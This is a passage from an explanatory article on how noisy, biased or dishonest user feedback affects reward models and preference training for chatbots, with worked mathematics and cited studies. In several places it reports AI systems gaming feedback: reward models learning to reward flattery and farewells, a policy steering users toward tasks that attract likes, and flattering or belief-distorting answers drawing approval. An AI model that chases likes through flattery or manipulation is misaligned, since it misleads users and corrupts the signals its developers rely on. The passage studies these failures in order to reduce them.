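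Herding also makes a large vote total less informative than it looks. Earlier, we saw that 101 independent votes almost always identify the better answer when 30% of voters err at random. Votes that follow one another aren't independent, so much of the lead of a comment with 101 votes may come from the first few. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the first vote without regard to content, so the resulting errors would largely cancel out across thousands of comments. Real first votes often come from friends, fans or people who watch a forum for new posts. Herding magnifies these people's preferences, which makes the error systematic. Muchnik and colleagues found that herding was stronger in some topics, including politics and business, and that it depended on whether users were reading friends or enemies. Herding doesn't affect likes in a private chat, where users can't see anyone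 else's votes.

### Different tastes and dishonest votes

Some feedback is accurate for the person who gave it but wrong as a general label. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. That doesn't mean everyone who asks for a pasta recipe wants a vegan one. They had a language model judge whether complaints in real chats should apply to every user with the same request, and it found that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions.

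Disagreement of this kind doesn't always do much damage to a reward model. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which of two responses was more engaging, then trained reward models on different versions of the labels. Before this training, their model matched a randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time, and it matched the annotators 66.8% of the time on pairs where all three agreed. Training on one random label per pair raised these figures to 60.2% and 71.0%. Training only on unanimous pairs did no better, reaching 70.9% on the pairs where all three agreed. The annotators' individual differences mostly cancelled out in training, but they almost hid the improvement when the team tested against single labels.

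A short calculation shows why. If a test label differs from the majority view with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the response, then a model that agrees with the majority a fraction $a$ of the time will appear to have an accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a real gain of 4 percentage points appears as only 1.6 points. Nie and colleagues warn that their result concerns engagement, which is a matter of taste, and that labels for factual accuracy may need stricter agreement.

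Averaging also hurts people with minority tastes. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these votes perfectly scores short answers $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than long ones. If the starting model produces both kinds equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives short answers 98% of the time. No one voted dishonestly or by mistake, but the 40% of users who prefer long answers will almost never get one.

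Other people vote dishonestly, to promote or bury content regardless of its quality. Genuine votes are so rare that a small coordinated group can supply a noticeable share of the total, and on a public forum herding may add to its influence. Because these votes all serve the same aim, they introduce a systematic error. They are also harder to deal with than a fixed bias, since the voters can adapt when a developer starts to filter them out. Liu and colleagues found a similar use of praise in LMSYS, where some users encouraged a model to continue with a harmful task. Such praise would produce a positive label for behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

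### Four biases in Meta's user signals

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict how users of Meta's social chatbots would react and found four patterns that made these models unsafe to use directly as optimisation targets.

| Bias | What users do | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | They often ignore an early clarifying question and react to the concrete answer that follows | To prefer long answers to clarifying questions |
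| End of the chat | They tend to tap thumbs up as a conversation ends, when thanks and good wishes are common | To reward flattery and farewells |
| Differences between tasks | They give different ratios of positive to negative reactions in, for example, romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the task instead of judging the answer |
| Earlier turns | They show in earlier messages whether they are pleased | To rely on the user's earlier mood instead of the latest response |

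All four are systematic, because each ties reactions to something a reward model can recognise in the text. They don't all affect training in the same way, though. We can split the reward model's output into two parts:

$$u(x,y) = a(x) + b(x,y).$$

The first part, $a(x)$, depends only on the prompt $x$, which includes the conversation so far. The second, $b(x,y)$, also depends on the response $y$. Differences between tasks and the user's earlier mood mostly affect $a(x)$, which is the same for every response to a given prompt and so has no effect on the best policy. But it still distorts comparisons of scores across prompts, for instance when a developer selects training examples. It may also make the reward model learn $b(x,y)$ less accurately, because inferring the task or the mood is already enough to predict most reactions.

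The separation fails if the response can make the conversation look like a different task. A flirtatious reply to an ordinary question might resemble romantic role-play and so receive the higher score that role-play gets. Over several turns, a policy could also steer users towards the tasks that attract the most likes.

Delayed feedback and reactions at the end of a chat directly affect $b(x,y)$. Suppose a user asks for a shorter cover letter without giving a length. Asking whether it must fit on one page may be the best response, but the user will probably answer the question without rating it and then like the finished letter. A model trained on such records learns to skip the question and write the letter. Reactions at the end of a chat also favour farewells, which matches the pattern Han and colleagues saw in heart reactions.

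Nie and colleagues report these biases as observations from a small study and don't say how large each one is. In the same study, predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up agreed closely with the reward model trained on annotators' judgments of which chatbot versions were better. So the signals contained useful information, even though the team judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

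### What people engage with and what they endorse

Even an honest, well-timed reaction may reflect what caught someone's attention rather than what they value. Researchers call the preferences people show through behaviour "revealed" and those they report when asked "stated". Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two on Twitter, whose ranking algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet.

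In February 2023 the team recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, the team collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. They also rated the emotions in each tweet and how hostile each political tweet was towards the other side.

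Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological list.

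The overall preference for the algorithm's choices is only limited evidence that the algorithm is good at predicting what users want. A chronological list isn't filtered for good tweets, so a good predictor should have beaten it easily. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study covered only a short period.

Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets that each participant said they most wanted, the selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had about as much hostility towards the participant's opponents. This part of the study was exploratory and had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, but it suggests that reflective judgments can be biased too, and that replacing likes with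 surveys would change the errors without removing them.

Likes may be one of the better kinds of engagement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held, such as tradition or concern for nature, with the values expressed in posts. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two, where 1 would mean the same order of priorities and −1 the reverse.

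| Posts that users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. This may be because people often reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation causally, and their data on personal reactions came from only 961 events by 149 people. A response can also match a person's values without being accurate or useful. Still, the results suggest that developers should trust a like more than a reply.

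Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they count any further message as a success. In Nam and colleagues' data from Google, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Part of this difference arises because longer conversations give users more chances to complain. But programmers also keep sending messages when the code doesn't work, and this measure would count their repeated attempts to fix it as approval.

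Users may also approve of a response because they can't tell that it is wrong. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand and pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake. Sometimes the mistake becomes clear only after the user has acted on the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases where the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or decisions. These potentially distorting conversations received thumbs up at an above-average rate, but the rate fell well below average where users had already acted on distorted judgments.

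Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed signs that the user had acted on distorted judgments or beliefs. The researchers treat their counts as a minimum, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Any like they gave at the time then stays in the training data with nothing to contradict it.

### How much signal remains

It is unclear how much a model can still learn from users despite all these errors. Researchers have tested this mainly with feedback that people write in their next message. Liu and colleagues trained two older seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on such feedback. Their simplest method used KTO, a training procedure that needs only a good or bad label for each response. They labeled a response good if the user praised it and bad if the user complained, so this method is the closest of theirs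 to training on likes.

They also trained Vicuna and Mistral on new answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. For some prompts they gave it only the original request, and for others they also included the first answer and the user's complaint. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers to both. The table gives the results with training data from WildChat, and higher scores are better.

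| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

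Using praise and complaints as labels did almost nothing for Vicuna, though it helped Mistral, which started from a much lower level. When GPT-4o-mini was given the complaint and wrote a new answer for the models to imitate, both models did better on MT-Bench but worse on WildBench than when they imitated answers written without the complaint. With data from LMSYS, including the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow those questions less closely.

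Some of the noise came from how the team identified feedback. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify users' messages, and in a check against hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 39% contained no feedback. The weak results therefore reflect GPT-4o-mini's misclassifications as well as users' errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that the usual tests fail to detect the benefit. They asked a model to revise a flawed answer twice, once with the user's complaint and once without. A second model checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. On 1,000 examples from real chats, including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for a small one, Qwen3-8B.

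The team then had a strong language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better revision without seeing the complaint. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, Gemini chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The remaining cases include ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that language models often fail to recognise improvements they couldn't have made themselves, and that changes of style sway them too easily.

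The figures from real chats depend on the model that checked whether problems were fixed, and people often disagreed with it. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. On 63 revisions from real chats, kappa was only 0.24. If the model and the human each called 70% of revisions fixed, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they actually agreed 68% of the time.

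Random errors by the checking model would make the benefit of feedback look smaller than it is. But the model was asked whether a revision addressed the complaint, so it may have credited revisions that repeated the user's point without solving the problem. It would also have credited revisions that obeyed a mistaken complaint. These errors would favour the revisions made with feedback. They would also undermine the test of the judge, because some of the answers the judge failed to choose may not have been better.

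The case is stronger in the team's second experiment, where the errors were known. The team had a model insert an error into each of 2,000 good answers, for example by reversing a condition in some code. Feedback that explained how to correct the error raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. Here the checking model and a human agreed well (kappa 0.81). The judge chose the fixed answer in 81% of the relevant cases for the small model, but in only 55% for the large one.

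Even the 55% is somewhat uncertain, since it comes from just 205 cases. The large model fixed about 1,700 of the 2,000 errors without feedback. If the checking model had wrongly marked 4% of those fixes as failures, about 70 of the 205 cases wouldn't belong in the comparison. However, another test supports the researchers' explanation. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge the small model's revisions, and it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time on problems it could solve without help and 72% on problems it could solve only with feedback.

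None of these experiments involved training a model on the feedback. Revising an answer in response to a complaint is easier than learning from thousands of complaints how to answer new questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they haven't shown this. They also removed praise and complaints that reflected personal taste, whereas Liu and colleagues used a much less filtered mixture. But Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade their trained models, and it may have missed real improvements. Settling the dispute would require training models on filtered complaints and grading them on problems with known answers.

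The result most relevant to likes comes from a smaller test with the artificial errors, in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much detail the feedback contained. They compared full instructions with a message that only named the problem and one that only said the answer was wrong.

| Feedback | Large model: errors fixed | Small model: errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| "Something is wrong" | 90% | 60% |
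| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

A thumbs down is closest to the second row, so most of the benefit came from details that a button can't convey. Users may not supply those details even if asked to write more. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people seldom give chatbots useful feedback, several participants said they found it hard to explain why a response was wrong. Real votes are also probably less reliable than the messages in this experiment, because the researchers had planted the errors the feedback described, and annotators who checked 64 of the altered answers confirmed that 92% were wrong.

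## What do wrong labels do to a reward model?

If labels are wrong at random, a reward model usually still ranks responses correctly, but it underestimates how much better one is than another. It can get the ranking wrong if error rates differ between kinds of response, or if it memorises individual mistakes. Wrong labels in the test data make both problems harder to notice.

### Random flips shrink the score gap

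Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in score between two responses, so that people prefer the first with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. Each label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$. A recorded vote for the first response is either a correct record of a preference for it or a flipped record of a preference for the second:

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

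If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 74\%$. A reward model that doesn't correct for the flips fits the 74%, so it learns a score gap of $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$ instead of the true gap of $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$.

| Flip rate | A true 90% appears as | Fitted gap | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
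|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |

When $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the better response still gets more than half of the recorded votes. At 0.5, each vote is equally likely to go to either response, and above 0.5 the worse response gets the majority.

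The last column follows from the same factor. Flips multiply a response's lead over 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$, while in close comparisons the random variation in the vote count stays about the same. A developer therefore needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to detect the smaller lead as reliably. Lopsided comparisons need a larger increase, because flips also make a nearly unanimous vote much more variable. For a pair with a true preference of 90%, 20% noise raises the requirement about sixfold.

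Flipped labels shrink large score gaps the most. With 20% flips, no response can get more than 80% of the recorded votes, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39, however large the true gap is. This can cause ranking errors even when noise is the same everywhere, because a reward model also has to rank responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose response A beats C 99% of the time, B beats D 90% of the time, and D beats C 90% of the time. The true scores put A 4.6 points above C and B 4.4 points above C. If annotators made only those three comparisons and 20% of their labels flipped, the fitted scores would put A only 1.35 points above C, but B 2.1 points above C. The model would then wrongly rank B above A, even though it ordered every compared pair correctly. Loss functions that include $\varepsilon$ can undo the shrinkage.

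A label that favours the lower-scoring response isn't always a flip in this sense, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for some disagreement about close pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores for 300,000 comparisons. When they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the higher-scoring response, 33.6% of the labels changed. Such errors fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, and they don't shrink the fitted gap.

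Aouad and colleagues then trained smaller reward models on different amounts of this data and used them for best-of-N sampling. With clean labels, the highest true score they reached rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same trend held with noisy labels but fitted the results less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.951 instead of 0.992 for the smallest model. The researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons to average out the noise. If the true score grows this slowly with data, collecting more labels is an expensive way to make up for noise.

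### Uneven noise can reverse the ranking

Likes are more exposed to ranking errors than side-by-side votes, because each response is judged alone and may have its own error rates. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that a user would call a response good after checking it. With the error rates $\rho_+(x)$ and $\rho_-(x)$ introduced earlier, the share of users who tap the like button is

$$\big(1-\rho_+(x)\big)\,q(x) + \rho_-(x)\,\big(1-q(x)\big).$$

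In the cover-letter example, the candid answer got likes from 0.3% of users and the warm one from 0.5%. These invented figures can arise even if the candid answer is much better:

| | Candid answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would call it good after checking | 80% | 40% |
| Like rate among those users | 0.35% | 0.8% |
| Like rate among the others | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Overall like rate | 0.30% | 0.50% |

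Likes are informative about any single answer, because people who would call it good are more likely to tap the button. The ranking reverses because praise raises the like rate both among people who would call the answer good and among those who wouldn't.

Side-by-side votes can have the same problem without any bias towards a type of response. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, but A is a technical answer that users find hard to judge, so 40% of the labels flip. B beats C 65% of the time and is easy to judge, so only 5% flip. In the data, A then wins 58% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 63.5%. The reward model ranks B above A, even though both flip rates are below 50%. More votes on each pair would confirm that A and B both beat C, but wouldn't show which of the two is better.

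### Memorised mistakes

So far we have assumed that a reward model learns the average label for each kind of comparison. In practice, most pairs have only one label, and a large model can fit that label directly.

The training loss encourages the model to fit wrong labels. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the size of each pair's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. If the model gives the better response a 90% chance of winning, the gradient has size 0.1 when the pair is labelled correctly and 0.9 when it is mislabelled. At first the correct labels have more influence because there are more of them and they share patterns. Once the model fits them well, much of the remaining gradient comes from the mislabelled pairs. A model with billions of parameters can then reduce its loss by associating the wrong label with some detail of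 the pair, such as an unusual phrase, and it may give wrong scores to new responses that share the detail.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the expected loss on an example with error probability $\rho(x)$ as

$$\big(1-\rho(x)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \rho(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}},$$

where the two terms are the losses on the correct and the wrong label. *CleanRM* (2026) derives a similar formula with separate error rates for good and bad responses. Both papers conclude that, where the error rate is high, the wrong label dominates and the model memorises it.

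The formula alone shows only that wrong labels make the model less confident, unless $\rho(x)$ exceeds 0.5 and the wrong label outweighs the correct one. If a response is good and 30% of such labels are wrong, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model predicts a 70% chance of a good label, so it still favours the correct label but with less confidence than it should. To memorise wrong labels when $\rho(x)$ is below 0.5, the model must also have enough capacity to single out individual examples, and it usually needs to see them several times.

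Reward models trained repeatedly on the same data fit it much more closely than new data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with five passes through 8,677 comparisons that annotators had rated on a seven-level scale. It predicted the exact rating for 60% of those comparisons but only 30% of new ones. Some of this gap is overfitting that would happen even with perfect labels. Aouad and colleagues used each comparison only once, so their models had little chance to memorise particular labels.

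### Experiments with deliberate errors

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested the effect of corrupting labels on purpose. Their data, from HelpSteer2, has seven label levels, from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (the first response is significantly better). Their reward model, based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, learns score thresholds that separate the levels.

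They corrupted 25% to 100% of the labels in two ways. "Random" noise replaced a label with one of the seven levels, chosen with equal probability. "Systematic shift" noise moved a label one level up or down. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models on two standard tests with clean labels, where guessing scores about 0.5.

| Labels corrupted | Shift: RewardBench | Shift: RM-Bench | Random: RewardBench | Random: RM-Bench |
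|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.669 | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.655 | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.647 | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Replacing a clear preference with a random label reverses it less than half the time, because only three of the seven levels favor the other response. Replacing half of the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of preferences and turns another 7% into ties, and accuracy on RewardBench falls by about nine points. Replacing three quarters of the labels reverses 32% of preferences, and the model still performs well above chance.

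The shifts do almost no harm, even when they affect every label. Each shift is equally likely to go up or down, so the error is random in the sense used here, although Afsharrad and colleagues say that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. A shift of one level also never reverses a preference. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

The experiment didn't test systematic errors that depend on the response, such as adding a level whenever a response is long or flattering. Thresholds that are the same for every pair couldn't correct for those errors. Small differences in the table also mean little. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 0.726 to 0.881 when the share of shifted labels went from 75% to 100%, and more noise is unlikely to have caused that.

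In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) had earlier measured how noisy preferences affect a language model trained directly on them. They labelled pairs of responses with an 11-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model, for summarising Reddit posts and for chat. The same reward model judged how often the trained model beat its starting version.

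Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The accelerating decline fits the calculation above, in which going from 10% to 20% noise less than doubles the number of labels needed, while going from 40% to 45% quadruples it.

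Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label error. One flipped every label with the same probability, one drew labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and one added random amounts to the scores before comparing them. All three did similar harm at equal error rates, and the researchers concluded that the harm depends on the rate of noise, not the type. But none of the three favoured a recognisable kind of response, so the conclusion doesn't extend to systematic errors.

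### Noisy test labels hide good models

Developers usually test a reward model on preference labels that they held back from training, and these contain errors too. Under the formula given earlier for test accuracy, if 25% of test labels flip at random, a reward model that is right 80% of the time will measure

$$0.25 + (1 - 2\times 0.25)\times 0.80 = 65\%.$$

If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model would score only 75%, and a rise in true accuracy from 80% to 84% would appear as a rise from 65% to 67%. A developer who tested these two models on separate samples would need about 4,500 pairs per model to distinguish them with reasonable confidence, compared with about 740 if the labels were clean.

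Systematic labelling errors can make a worse reward model score higher on test labels than a better one, whereas random flips leave the better model ahead on average. In the earlier case, one pair in ten compares a flattering answer with a candid one. Of the labels on those pairs, 60% wrongly favour flattery, and 5% of the labels on the other pairs are wrong. A perfect reward model agrees with 89.5% of the test labels, while a model that always prefers flattery but is otherwise perfect agrees with 91.5%.

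In Meta's experiment with three annotators per pair, described earlier, single annotators' labels hid the benefit of training on unanimous pairs almost completely, showing a gain of only 0.01 percentage points. Nie and colleagues also trained a model that reads both responses together, with these results:

| Training labels | Accuracy on one random annotator's labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
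|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three annotators' labels | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Here too, most of the improvement showed up only on the agreed test set. But annotators are more likely to agree when one response is clearly better, so the unanimous pairs are probably easier as well as more reliably labelled, and cleaner labels don't explain all of the higher accuracy on them. Unanimity also doesn't rule out a bias that all three annotators share.

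Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree greatly reduces the error rate but discards most of the pairs, which helps explain why the three kinds of training labels gave similar results. Suppose each of three annotators errs independently 30% of the time. All three will agree on about 37 of every 100 pairs, and about 7% of those unanimous labels will still be wrong.

One label with error rate $\varepsilon$ is worth roughly $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean labels by the rule in the first table, so the 37 unanimous labels are worth about 27 clean ones. The same 300 judgments spread over 300 different pairs would be worth about 48 clean labels. If errors are random, a developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect one judgment per pair for training and save repeated judgments for the test set.

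### How noisy are the standard datasets?

Pan and colleagues estimate that 39% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, which people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a classifier's predictions favor a different one strongly enough. Nobody checked by hand whether the flagged labels were wrong.

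| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | Reddit voters | 47.8% |

The format of the data may explain much of the HH-RLHF figure. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, almost exactly twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues give for Anthropic's data, so they probably split each pair and labeled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. But an annotator's choice shows only that one response was better than the other. If the quality of the two responses is independent, both are worse than the median in a quarter of pairs, so a quarter of the responses labeled good are below the median. Likewise, a quarter of those labeled bad are above it. Someone who judged each response alone, with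 perfect knowledge of its quality, would dispute 25% of the labels even if every annotator had chosen correctly.

Cleanlab doesn't flag a label just because the classifier's prediction differs from it, so with a perfect classifier it would flag fewer than 25% of labels. With a weak classifier it would flag more. If the classifier's predictions were unrelated to the labels, Cleanlab would flag about half of them in a balanced dataset, which is close to the figure for SHP. A high percentage can therefore mean that the labels are poor or that the classifier can't predict them.

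Other results also suggest that 39% is too high. If that share of labels were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of them. But in a table compiled by Gao and colleagues, AI annotators disagreed with Anthropic's labels on only about 28% to 30% of pairs, so random errors can affect at most about 30% of the labels. The gap is larger for SHP, where 48% random errors would limit accuracy to 52%, but a model trained on SHP reached 72% to 73%. Systematic errors could still be more common than these limits allow, since a model can learn or share them and so agree with the wrong labels.

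The table by Gao and colleagues puts the noise in preferences used for alignment at roughly 20% to 40%, but it includes cases where a reward model disagrees with human labels. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model or the label is wrong. Gao and colleagues treat these cases as the reward model's mistakes, while Pan and colleagues count a human label as suspect when Cleanlab's classifier disagrees with it.

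Disagreement between people also doesn't necessarily mean that someone made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes, allowing more than one cause per pair.

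| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response, which annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Differences of taste or interpretation contributed to more than three quarters of the disagreements. Developers often replace such divided judgments with the majority's choice, which hides the disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined labels predicted an average helpfulness difference of 1.57 points on a five-point scale for pairs on which annotators agreed, and still predicted 1.34 points for pairs on which they strongly disagreed. Random flips make a reward model's predicted differences too small, but here combining the labels made them too large for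 pairs with strong disagreement.

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had annotators rejudge a sample of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and also found few plain mistakes. Where these annotators disagreed, the main reasons were different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%).

In other pairs, the new annotators agreed that both responses were bad, often because both gave harmful advice or false information. The original annotators could not reject both, so they had to choose one, perhaps at random. In a pairwise loss, such a label only ranks one bad answer above another. If a developer splits the pair into single responses, the same label marks a bad answer as good. Flagging that label would then be justified, even though the original annotator made no mistake.

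*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of methods for cleaning preference data, points out that there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct. No published figure therefore gives the true error rate of HH-RLHF. The paper instead judges each method by training language models on the cleaned data and testing how well they behave.

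## Which training losses tolerate wrong preference labels?

A developer who can't remove wrong labels can change the training loss to reduce their effect. Some losses assume a noise rate and correct for it on average, while others limit how much any single label can affect the model. Both approaches work best when errors are random, and most published tests create such errors by swapping the labels in a random share of pairs.

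The same formulas apply to reward models and to DPO. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model favours the response labelled better. In a reward model, $m$ is the difference between the two scores, $r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$. In DPO it is $\beta\,[h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)]$. The ordinary loss is $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, and reversing the label turns it into $\ell(-m)$.

### Correcting for an assumed noise rate

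Label smoothing mixes the recorded label with its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing to DPO. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the loss on a single label is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance of being preferred. Higher confidence increases the loss, which discourages the model from memorising wrong labels.

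However, smoothing adds to the shrinkage that random flips cause. In the earlier example, a true preference of 90% appeared as 74% in data with 20% flips. A smoothed loss fits $0.8\times 0.74 + 0.2\times 0.26 = 64\%$, which gives a score gap of 0.59. The ordinary loss gives a gap of 1.05, and the true gap is 2.20.

Some developers vary the smoothing according to how strongly annotators say they prefer a response. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a version that sets the target at 95% for the strongest preferences and 65% for the weakest. They object that such numbers are arbitrary because they are not based on a model of how annotators choose their ratings.

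Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. To derive their formula, we look for weights $a$ and $b$ on the recorded and the reversed label such that the expected loss equals the loss on the clean label. Let $m$ now be the margin in favour of the truly preferred response. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right and the loss is $a\,\ell(m)+b\,\ell(-m)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is flipped and the two terms change places. For the average to equal $\ell(m)$, we need

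$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b = 1, \qquad \varepsilon\, a + (1-\varepsilon)\,b = 0.$$

The solution is $a=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ and $b=-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which gives the loss of robust DPO, or rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Smoothing adds some of the reversed label, and robust DPO subtracts it.

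| Noise rate | Smoothing: recorded label | Smoothing: reversed label | Robust DPO: recorded label | Robust DPO: reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | −2 |

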